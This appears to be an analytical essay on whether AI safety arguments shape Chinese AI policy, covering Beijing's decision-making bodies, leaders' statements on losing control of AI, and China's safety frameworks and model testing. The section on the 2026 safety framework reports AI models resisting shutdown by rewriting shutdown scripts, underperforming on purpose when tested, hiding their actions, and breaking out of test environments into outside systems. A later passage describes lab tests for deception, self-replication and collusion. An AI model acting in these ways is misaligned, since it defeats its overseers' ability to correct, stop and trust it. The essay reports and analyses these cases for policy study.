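# Can safety arguments move Chinese AI policy? How Beijing's leaders and advisers form their views on existential risk

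## Who makes AI policy in Beijing, and what would it mean to move it?

China's AI policy consists of the plans, regulations, technical standards and diplomatic positions through which the Chinese Communist Party and the government steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it concerns economic growth and control over online content. But some of China's best-known computer scientists warn that future systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, dates the first such warnings to around 2020. China and the United States are the two main builders of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so whether these arguments can change Chinese policy matters well outside China. Answering that question requires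 knowing who in Beijing decides, and how an outsider could tell that an argument had influenced them.

### The basic terms

Existential risk (生存风险) is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity could recover from it.

Loss of control (失控) means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that issues most AI rules, guided the drafting of a 2024 risk framework that includes such a scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The CAC also uses the term for smaller failures,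 such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) misbehaving at work.

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI anquan may be worried about a system escaping human control, a system being hacked, or a chatbot discussing Tiananmen. Sheehan and some other analysts write "safety/security" when the context does not make the meaning clear.

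### Who decides

The Party ranks above the government in China, and Xi Jinping leads the Party. The Party's top governing body is the Politburo, whose inner circle is the seven-member Standing Committee. Xi chairs the committee's meetings and sets their agendas, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Observers expect him to take a fourth five-year term in about a year. Only 74 percent of members attended an October 2026 Party meeting that confirmed a round of purges, the lowest share since Mao's time according to an analyst in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Anyone arguing for a change in AI policy that requires sacrifices probably has to convince Xi, or the few people he trusts, in the end.

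The Party's central commissions sit between these leaders and the ministries. Each is a committee of senior figures that directs one field of policy. Xi founded the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2014 to tighten the Party's control of the internet. He has since handed the chair to Cai Qi, his chief of staff and a member of the Standing Committee, according to three unnamed officials cited in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*. The Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 under Ding Xuexiang, another Standing Committee member, who also oversees economic planning as executive vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding discussed AI governance with Tim Cook and other foreign members of a business school's advisory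 board in October 2026.

The commissions give direction and approval but rarely write rules. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies below them, while the big development plans of 2017 and 2025 came from the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describe a division of labour roughly like this:

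| Body | Work on AI | Line to the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; registers models and requires tests before release | Cai Qi, through the cyberspace commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry | Ding Xuexiang formally; Vice-Premier He Lifeng through former colleagues |
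| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on where the science is going; funds national projects | Ding Xuexiang, through the science commission |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses and technical standards; co-signs the CAC's rules | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Represents China in AI diplomacy, with its arms control department coordinating | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
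| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Security bodies in which Cai Qi has a post |

The Commerce Ministry controls technology exports, the Ministry of Public Security polices networks, and the armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel. Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, for instance, and he cannot say how well it works. The names of officeholders also go out of date quickly. The national legislature removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

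These bodies compete for control of AI policy. The order in which agencies sign a regulation is one measure of their influence, and Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that such rankings affect budgets and careers. The CAC dominated from 2020 to 2022. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) still called it the clear leader, but thought its position could weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. When the rules on generative AI came out in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, ahead of five other agencies. That same year, a new data agency under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's power, and its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT eventually took over. MIIT heads the ten departments that issued the AI ethics rules described in CnTechPost's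 *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026).

This rivalry makes it harder to turn a warning into action. The Asia Society finds that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier AI risks and has authority over all the agencies concerned. The institutes that can test models cannot order anyone to act on the results, and the MFA lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. For example, He Lifeng, who handles trade with Washington, led the Chinese side at the September 2026 talks with the United States in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) placed the AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Anyone who convinced the trade delegation of a risk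 would still need it to convince the regulators.

China's AI policy elite includes the top leaders, the officials who run the ministries, and the academics and think-tank researchers who advise them. Sheehan observes that technology executives have less of a public voice than in the United States; academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on policy. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is one such adviser. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Neither man can issue rules, so their influence depends on how their advice reaches leaders and officials.

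### Four levels of change

The smallest change in policy is a statement. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", but this did not require companies to do anything.

Official guidance goes further, because it shows companies and lower officials what the centre wants. The CAC's 2024 framework, for example, classifies risks and sets out principles for handling them, but carries no penalties of its own. Such guidance can become firmer over time. According to Sheehan, the framework's expanded 2025 edition now serves as a roadmap for new technical standards.

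A third level is a new institution, which gives some people the ongoing job of working on the problem. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think-tanks that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes.

The fourth level is a binding limit that imposes a real burden. China has no single AI law yet. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reports that the NDRC promised faster work on one at a November 2026 briefing. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the CAC and other agencies have instead issued binding rules one technology at a time. The generative AI rules of July 2023 are the clearest example. They require developers to register their services with the CAC and undergo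 security assessments, and Singer and Sheehan describe the detailed standards that followed as highly burdensome. The main aim was to keep chatbots within the Party's limits on speech, so the rules are not evidence of concern about extinction.

A change at a lower level can sometimes have a larger effect than one at a higher level. A good technical standard might change more than the founding of CnAISDA did, because CnAISDA as a body does not test models. A legal duty can also have no practical effect. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce.

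Still, a limit that slows China's own AI laboratories is much better evidence of persuasion than a speech, because an unconvinced government has little reason to adopt such a limit. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and leaders who believe it will be reluctant to slow those laboratories. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that convinced leaders would always give a speech about human control, and that unconvinced leaders would give it nine times in ten for appearances. Hearing the speech then multiplies the odds that they are convinced by only 1.1. If convinced leaders would impose the limit half the time and unconvinced leaders one time in ten, seeing the limit multiplies the odds by five. The absence of a limit roughly halves the odds, which is far from proof of indifference, because leaders may accept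 the danger but fear falling behind even more.

### Persuasion, events and other interests

Even when decision-makers impose a limit that hurts their other goals, we can't tell from the limit alone why they did it. They may have been persuaded in the strict sense, meaning that an argument, or the evidence behind it, led them to believe something new about AI risk and they acted on that belief. They may instead have been reacting to an event, such as an accident or a rival's breakthrough. Or they may have imposed the limit to serve some other interest and used safety to justify it.

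In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of some of the largest models, and its spokesperson listed among the aims to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls could hurt Chinese companies looking for customers abroad, and that potential loss of business, taken alone, would be serious evidence that officials care about safety. But the same package covers solar and biomedical technologies in which China holds a growing edge, so it looks like an effort to protect a lead. The draft also leaves out open-source technology already in the public domain and offers streamlined licences for open-source exports. Officials worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to exempt models that anyone can download.

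Events explain much of the earlier record. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders, alarmed at the gap, loosened their approach and gave the NDRC its coordinating role. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear it, and relax when they feel behind. On their account, stricter rules after the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the frontier in early 2025 would not require any change in leaders' views on catastrophe. They admit that the cycle is harder to apply to the present, because confidence in Chinese AI has risen while the economy has stayed weak.

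CnAISDA came out of mixed motives. In 2024 Chinese officials wanted to join a new international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told them that China would first need an institute of its own. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to found one, and the bureaucracy argued through the autumn over who would own it. This account is Sheehan's, based partly on what people told him. The experts may well have been acting on conviction, and the officials above them on a wish to be invited into the network.

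The leadership deliberates in private, so outsiders can only compare how well each possible cause predicts the visible details, starting with the wording and its date. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, MOST's expert committee called for AI to be "always under human control". Sheehan points out that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained nearly the same phrase. The language therefore probably passed from advisers to leaders. It is less clear whether the leaders also adopted the advisers' reasons, because ChatGPT's release and an international AI summit in Britain, then weeks away, may have given them other reasons to use it.

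Comparing successive drafts of a rule can link a change to particular advice. The CAC's draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, the technology company Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. This is good evidence that Chinese experts can alter a binding rule, but weaker evidence that they can persuade a reluctant leadership, because officials had their own reasons to go easy on business, with youth unemployment at 21.3 percent in June. The experts were also asking for less regulation, whereas advisers warning of catastrophe would be asking for more.

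Logogram's blog essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many expert warnings appear in Chinese, on local platforms or before purely Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. Experts avoid contradicting the Party's position in public, but they have more freedom where the leadership has not settled on one. Their statements are therefore a better guide to their beliefs before an official line exists than after.

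Interviews with participants help fill the gaps, though they are usually second-hand and rarely reach the top leaders. The strongest evidence that safety arguments had moved policy would be a limit on Chinese frontier AI that addressed self-replication or power-seeking rather than content. The limit would come with no trade advantage or foreign invitation, and officials would have kept it in force after Chinese laboratories had fallen behind.

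## What have China's leaders said about losing control of AI?

Speeches are weaker evidence of belief than a limit that held back China's own laboratories, but they come from the people whose beliefs matter most. Chinese officials also tend to reuse approved phrases for years, so a new one is worth noticing. In October 2023 the leadership asked AI developers to keep their systems under human control. In July 2026 Xi told an audience in Shanghai that measures against loss of control (失控) had to keep up with the technology. Between those two statements, leaders mostly used the word "controllable", which can mean two quite different things.

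### Human control in 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international rules on AI, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that AI came with "hard-to-predict risks and challenges".

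The full text followed two days later, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Near the start, the *Initiative* says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity", though the Chinese (攸关全人类命运) is closer to "concerns the fate of all humanity". The sentence is poor evidence of a specific fear of extinction, even though it sounds like one. The word for fate, 命运, is also part of Xi's main foreign-policy slogan, the "community with a shared future for mankind", which appears in the next paragraph and which Chinese diplomats attach to almost any global issue.

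Human control comes up in the fifth of eleven proposals, which is addressed to "R&D entities" (研发主体), the companies and institutes that build AI. They should make their systems easier to explain and predict, improve the accuracy of their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review and trace. Human control looks like one item on this list of good engineering practices. The drafters did not use the word 失控 ("loss of control") or describe how people might lose control. They gave more space to other concerns, including equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty, and opposition to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", presumably a complaint about American export restrictions.

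Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that the world had to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His language was more pointed than anything in Xi's own initiative that autumn. The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. An ambassador speaks for his government, but he is several ranks below the leaders who decide policy.

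In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, along with the United States, the European Union and others. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable AI models. This is the strongest language about AI risk that China endorsed in this period, but it's hard to know how far it reflects the leadership's views. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, who had been an AI researcher. The wording had to suit twenty-nine parties, and it committed none of them to anything new. As Sheehan points out, Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making, so they had good reason to sign whether or not they shared the declaration's concern about AI.

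### The Third Plenum

Domestic documents are better evidence on this point, because they aren't written to win a seat at a foreign summit. The Party's Central Committee holds a "third plenum" about once every five years to set economic and social policy. On 18 July 2024, it adopted the *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization*, which runs to 50 pages and 300 reform measures, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Only one clause deals with AI safety. In the official English version, the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

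The Chinese phrase, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, contains the ambiguous word anquan. Sheehan tries to work out its meaning from where the clause appears. It is in the section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster prevention and relief. It follows items on food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, and comes directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity. A separate section covers content produced by generative AI. Sheehan concludes that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and he is confident that they did not mean politically sensitive content.

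Sheehan's argument is strong against the reading that the drafters meant content, since they had an obvious place to address content and did so there. But I doubt we can conclude much more from it, and Sheehan leaves open which threats the Party had in mind.

Food and drug safety is mostly everyday product regulation, and the item closest to the clause is cybersecurity. An official worried about hackers using AI to shut down a power grid would have put the clause in the same place.

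The official explainer released with the decision gives little support to the loss-of-control reading. It mentions AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but does not refer explicitly to the dangers that worry frontier safety researchers. A later op-ed in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be safe and controllable. Both pieces had some official standing, and Sheehan calls the overall picture mixed.

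Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, also found an economic purpose in the clause. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) calls an oversight system an unavoidable response to AI's risks, but also a first step toward clearing institutional obstacles and releasing new economic growth. An official could support the clause for economic reasons without believing that AI was especially dangerous.

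### Two meanings of "controllable"

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018 according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At these sessions an outside expert lectures the members, who discuss the lecture before Xi speaks. The public sees only a summary. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the April 2025 lecture, and the summary does not include what he said about risk.

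The bilingual text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) uses the word 可控 ("controllable") twice, with a different meaning each time. Xi first called for an "autonomous, controllable" (自主可控) base of AI hardware and software, in a passage about high-end chips, where the worry is that a foreign government could cut China off. Three paragraphs later, after mentioning "unprecedented risks and challenges", he asked for laws, ethical standards and an emergency response system to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Here "controllable" could refer to people's control over machines.

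A system can be controllable in one sense but not the other. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model on Chinese chips, and the model copies itself to outside servers and resists attempts to shut it down. Beijing does not depend on Washington for the model, but nobody controls it. An American model in a Chinese hospital might follow all its users' instructions, but Beijing would still regard it as uncontrollable because the American company could withdraw it at any time.

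Party control over technology includes political control. A chatbot that discusses banned subjects is out of the Party's control even if it does exactly what its user asks. According to Sheehan, when senior leaders used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" before 2024, the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems.

The two kinds of control overlap. The Party could not control a system that nobody could stop, so a leader who cared only about the Party's power would still have reason to fear one. This may be why the formula's vagueness causes so little trouble in Beijing. The vagueness matters more when officials choose what to fund, because spending on domestic chips will not stop a model from deceiving its developers.

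Leaders kept to general language for the rest of 2025. Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries must weigh AI development against security risks, as reported in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). The Chinese government released an action plan at the same event, and the translation in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same phrase as in April, "unprecedented risks and challenges".

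The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is no more specific. The Party's proposal for the plan, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, discusses AI in a passage on "Digital China" that begins with breakthroughs in basic theory, core technologies and computing power. The Party also calls for better AI governance through laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards, the same list Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025. The list mentions no particular danger.

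### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, eight years after China began hosting it, and spoke on live television, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported (Khaliq 2026). Much of what he said about risk was familiar. The table compares the Chinese wording of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), with the leadership's earlier statements.

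| Wording in July 2026 | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023, as a duty of developers |
| Systems for monitoring technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies | Politburo session, April 2025, in almost identical words |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | A standard formula for years |
| "Inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) | In neither the 2023 Initiative nor the April 2025 summary |
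| Measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) | January 2026, about future technologies in general |

The Chinese formula has not changed, although the official English version translates it as "safe, secure and controllable" and earlier translations had "safe, reliable and controllable".

In 2023 the phrase about human control described a task for developers, but in 2026 Xi put it at the end of a sentence about laws, monitoring and emergency response, which are mostly the work of governments. This suggests the leadership had come to think that the state must secure human control and not leave it to companies alone.

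The most important words in the speech are "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech, that Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, but that the speech was his first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. His other remarks that January had a different emphasis. Speaking to ministers, he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation". TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports his warnings about reckless spending by provinces and the uniform imposition of AI tools.

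Xi used the phrase near the end of the Shanghai speech, in a sentence built on the pattern 越是……越要, "the more … the more". In a fairly literal translation, the faster AI technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control. The official English, "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", loses some of that connection. The Chinese wording counts against reading the phrase as a remark about sovereignty, because faster progress in AI does not obviously make China more dependent on foreign suppliers. It does make it harder for people to understand and supervise the systems they build. But it could also make social disruption harder to manage, so Xi was not necessarily referring to machines that resist their operators.

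Arcesati sees another clue in the phrase "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks would come from the technology itself, such as a flaw in a model's design, and secondary risks from its effects on society. The distinction might mean that Xi worries about AI systems behaving unpredictably. But she finds no clear sign, in the speech or other policy signals, that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match those of the people responsible for it. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before, leaned towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. A society could gradually lose that kind of control even if every AI system worked as designed.

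In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pays more attention to how prominently Xi treated the subject. She writes that leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it in a brief catch-all, whereas Xi gave it a substantial place, as he had a few days earlier at a national science conference. She links the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind, the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed distant. Now that they are close to the frontier, China has more reason to prepare for those dangers and more to gain from appearing responsible to foreign governments and customers. Lu does not claim to know which motive is stronger.

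Risk was still only one of Xi's four main points. The others were open innovation, cultural diversity and global governance, and his point on risk ended with a complaint about countries that overstretch national security and put their own security above that of others. State media did not make loss of control the headline. The short English summary in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) includes human control and the complaint about national security, but omits "loss of control" and "inherent and secondary risks".

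### The reply to American researchers

In September 2026 several people at American AI companies gave unusually blunt warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. On 15 September journalists asked China's Foreign Ministry about these concerns, giving an official an easy chance to agree or disagree.

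The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that as AI developed at "incredible speed", it was "all the more important" to develop it for good, calibrate regulation, and promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", Rediff reported. Xi's July sentence made the same points in the same order, with the same "the more … the more" construction. Guo also repeated the phrases "inherent and secondary risks" and "safe, reliable and controllable". He added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

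Within two months, Xi's new phrase had become the standard answer to a question about AI killing everyone. Because Guo, the spokesperson, relied so closely on an existing speech, his answer reveals little about how the leadership reacted to the warnings themselves. But he could have called the warnings American hype or a pretext for holding China back, and he chose to use the leadership's own language about control.

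### Extinction and slowing down

No Chinese leader mentions human extinction or uses the term for existential risk (生存风险) in these statements. China Media Project (2024), which studies the Party's language, reported that Politburo members had acknowledged that AI could have "disastrous impacts on humanity", but that wording is the group's own. A commentary on the internet regulator's website did refer to threats to "human survival", but The Straits Times attributes the commentary to an expert.

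The memo by MIRI quotes Xi, Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang on governance and risk. The word "extinction" appears in it only in remarks by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could wipe out humankind. MIRI had every reason to include a leader's warning about extinction if it knew of one, so the lack of one is useful evidence that no leader has given such a warning publicly.

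No leader in these texts endorses slowing AI development. Ding came closest at Davos in January 2025, when he said that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an expression for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He called for robust international rules but did not ask anyone to build less capable systems. Xi, in Shanghai, compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The Chinese term, 千里马, means a horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, so he probably did not want AI to slow down.

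Their silence on both subjects is weaker evidence about what they believe. A leader who privately feared extinction would have good reason to keep quiet, since saying so would lead people to ask why China was racing to build the technology. The Politburo discussed Zheng's lecture in a closed meeting in April 2025, and the official summary reports only that the members "listened attentively".

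## Has China changed what it does, or only what it says?

China has done more about catastrophic AI risk than make speeches, but it has not yet adopted a limit that holds back its own laboratories for that reason. Since 2024 regulators have sponsored three editions of a guide to AI risks, a state-backed laboratory has tested models for dangerous abilities, and large companies have signed safety promises. The rules that companies must obey are mostly about other things, such as political content and the protection of users. On the four levels of change, the main measures look like this:

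| Level | Main measures | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Company safety commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Direct, but voluntary |
| Official guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026; guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Direct, and more detailed each year |
| New institution | CnAISDA; a working group on AI safety standards | Partial; neither can stop a model's release |
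| Binding limit | Rules on generative AI, content labels and human-like AI services | Little or none |

### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards under the CAC, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 and has revised it every September since. All three editions cover loss of control, but the drafters' view of it has changed.

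The 2024 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* described a future AI that copies itself and competes with people. The 2025 version added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the starting point, according to The Straits Times. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes things that had already happened, citing industry reports of models that refused a user's order to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task. In other reported cases, models noticed that they were in a test and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The last example presumably refers to the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models.

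The preface adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. This is closer to the language of existential risk than anything in the leaders' speeches.

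| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | A future AI copies itself and competes with humans | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Current models resist shutdown, deceive testers and attack outside systems; self-improvement may outrun human control |
| Countermeasures | General technical and management controls for each type of risk | Human control at critical stages; "circuit breakers"; weapons data kept out of training | Limited permissions for agents and human approval of high-risk operations; five grades of risk |
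| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance, which regulators can use as a yardstick |

The framework also helps explain the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) in Xi's Shanghai speech. The phrase matches two of TC260's three categories of risk; the third covers the ways people apply AI. In the 2026 edition, inherent risks include biased training data and models that deceive their testers, while secondary risks include harm to the environment and AI escaping human control. If Xi's speechwriters took the phrase from the framework, as seems likely, it covers loss of control along with many mundane problems.

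The countermeasures have become more concrete. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the 2025 edition proposes that people keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes that developers build "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training.

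The 2026 edition has a nine-page appendix on agents. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"), compares the appendix's approach to managing staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it must cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running.

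These precautions are sensible for an agent in an office, but they would do less against a model that hides its abilities, because whoever approves an operation has to recognise that it is dangerous. Circuit breakers are also of little use for open-weight models, since a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. The 2026 drafters admit that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers can't repair every copy. The 2025 edition recommended only better assessment to deal with the danger that flaws in an open model will spread to everything built on it, a response Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

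None of the three editions binds anyone by itself. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, told state television that regulators can still measure companies against the 2026 edition (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), Li Yangchun, an official researcher, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That system is unfinished. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails.

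China can turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first edition came out, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with a similar document. But in October 2025, the standards they could cite as already in force covered labels on AI-generated content. Such labels help the state control information and help the public spot fakes, but they don't stop a model from copying itself.

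### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments. An industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think-tank of the industry ministry, organised the commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul.

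Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Keeping this promise could mean withholding a model that had been very expensive to build. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of 2025, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

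Companies restated the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, under CnAISDA's name and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, then China's most famous laboratory, did not sign the new version. It may have objected to the wording, or only seen no benefit in signing again. Either way, it kept its standing in the industry without signing, which shows how little pressure the government was applying.

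### Tests by a state-backed laboratory

In a more substantial step that same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and damage to society as a whole. For the most severe dangers, it sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

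The researchers tested seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it on biology and chemistry. On deception and self-replication, only some of the reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) crossed the yellow line. Later tests in the same programme looked at agents that pick up bad habits as they learn from experience. Reminding these agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

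The choice of tests matters as much as the scores. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons of mass destruction, and the Shanghai team used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. A laboratory studying only censorship would not need that software. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that CAICT also added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has some interest in showing that such work is spreading, but the new test categories are a matter of record.

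Neither organisation can order a company to act on a bad result, so their work is hard to place on the four-level scale. It has less authority than official guidance, but it involves actual testing, and if a regulator later wanted to require such tests, Chinese institutions would already know how to run them.

### What the binding rules cover

The registration and security assessments that the CAC has required since 2023 serve mainly to control content, and concerns such as privacy and discrimination are secondary in China's binding AI rules, as Sheehan and Singer observe. No Chinese rule appears to require developers to check before release whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, copy itself or resist being shut down. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a model over any of these capabilities.

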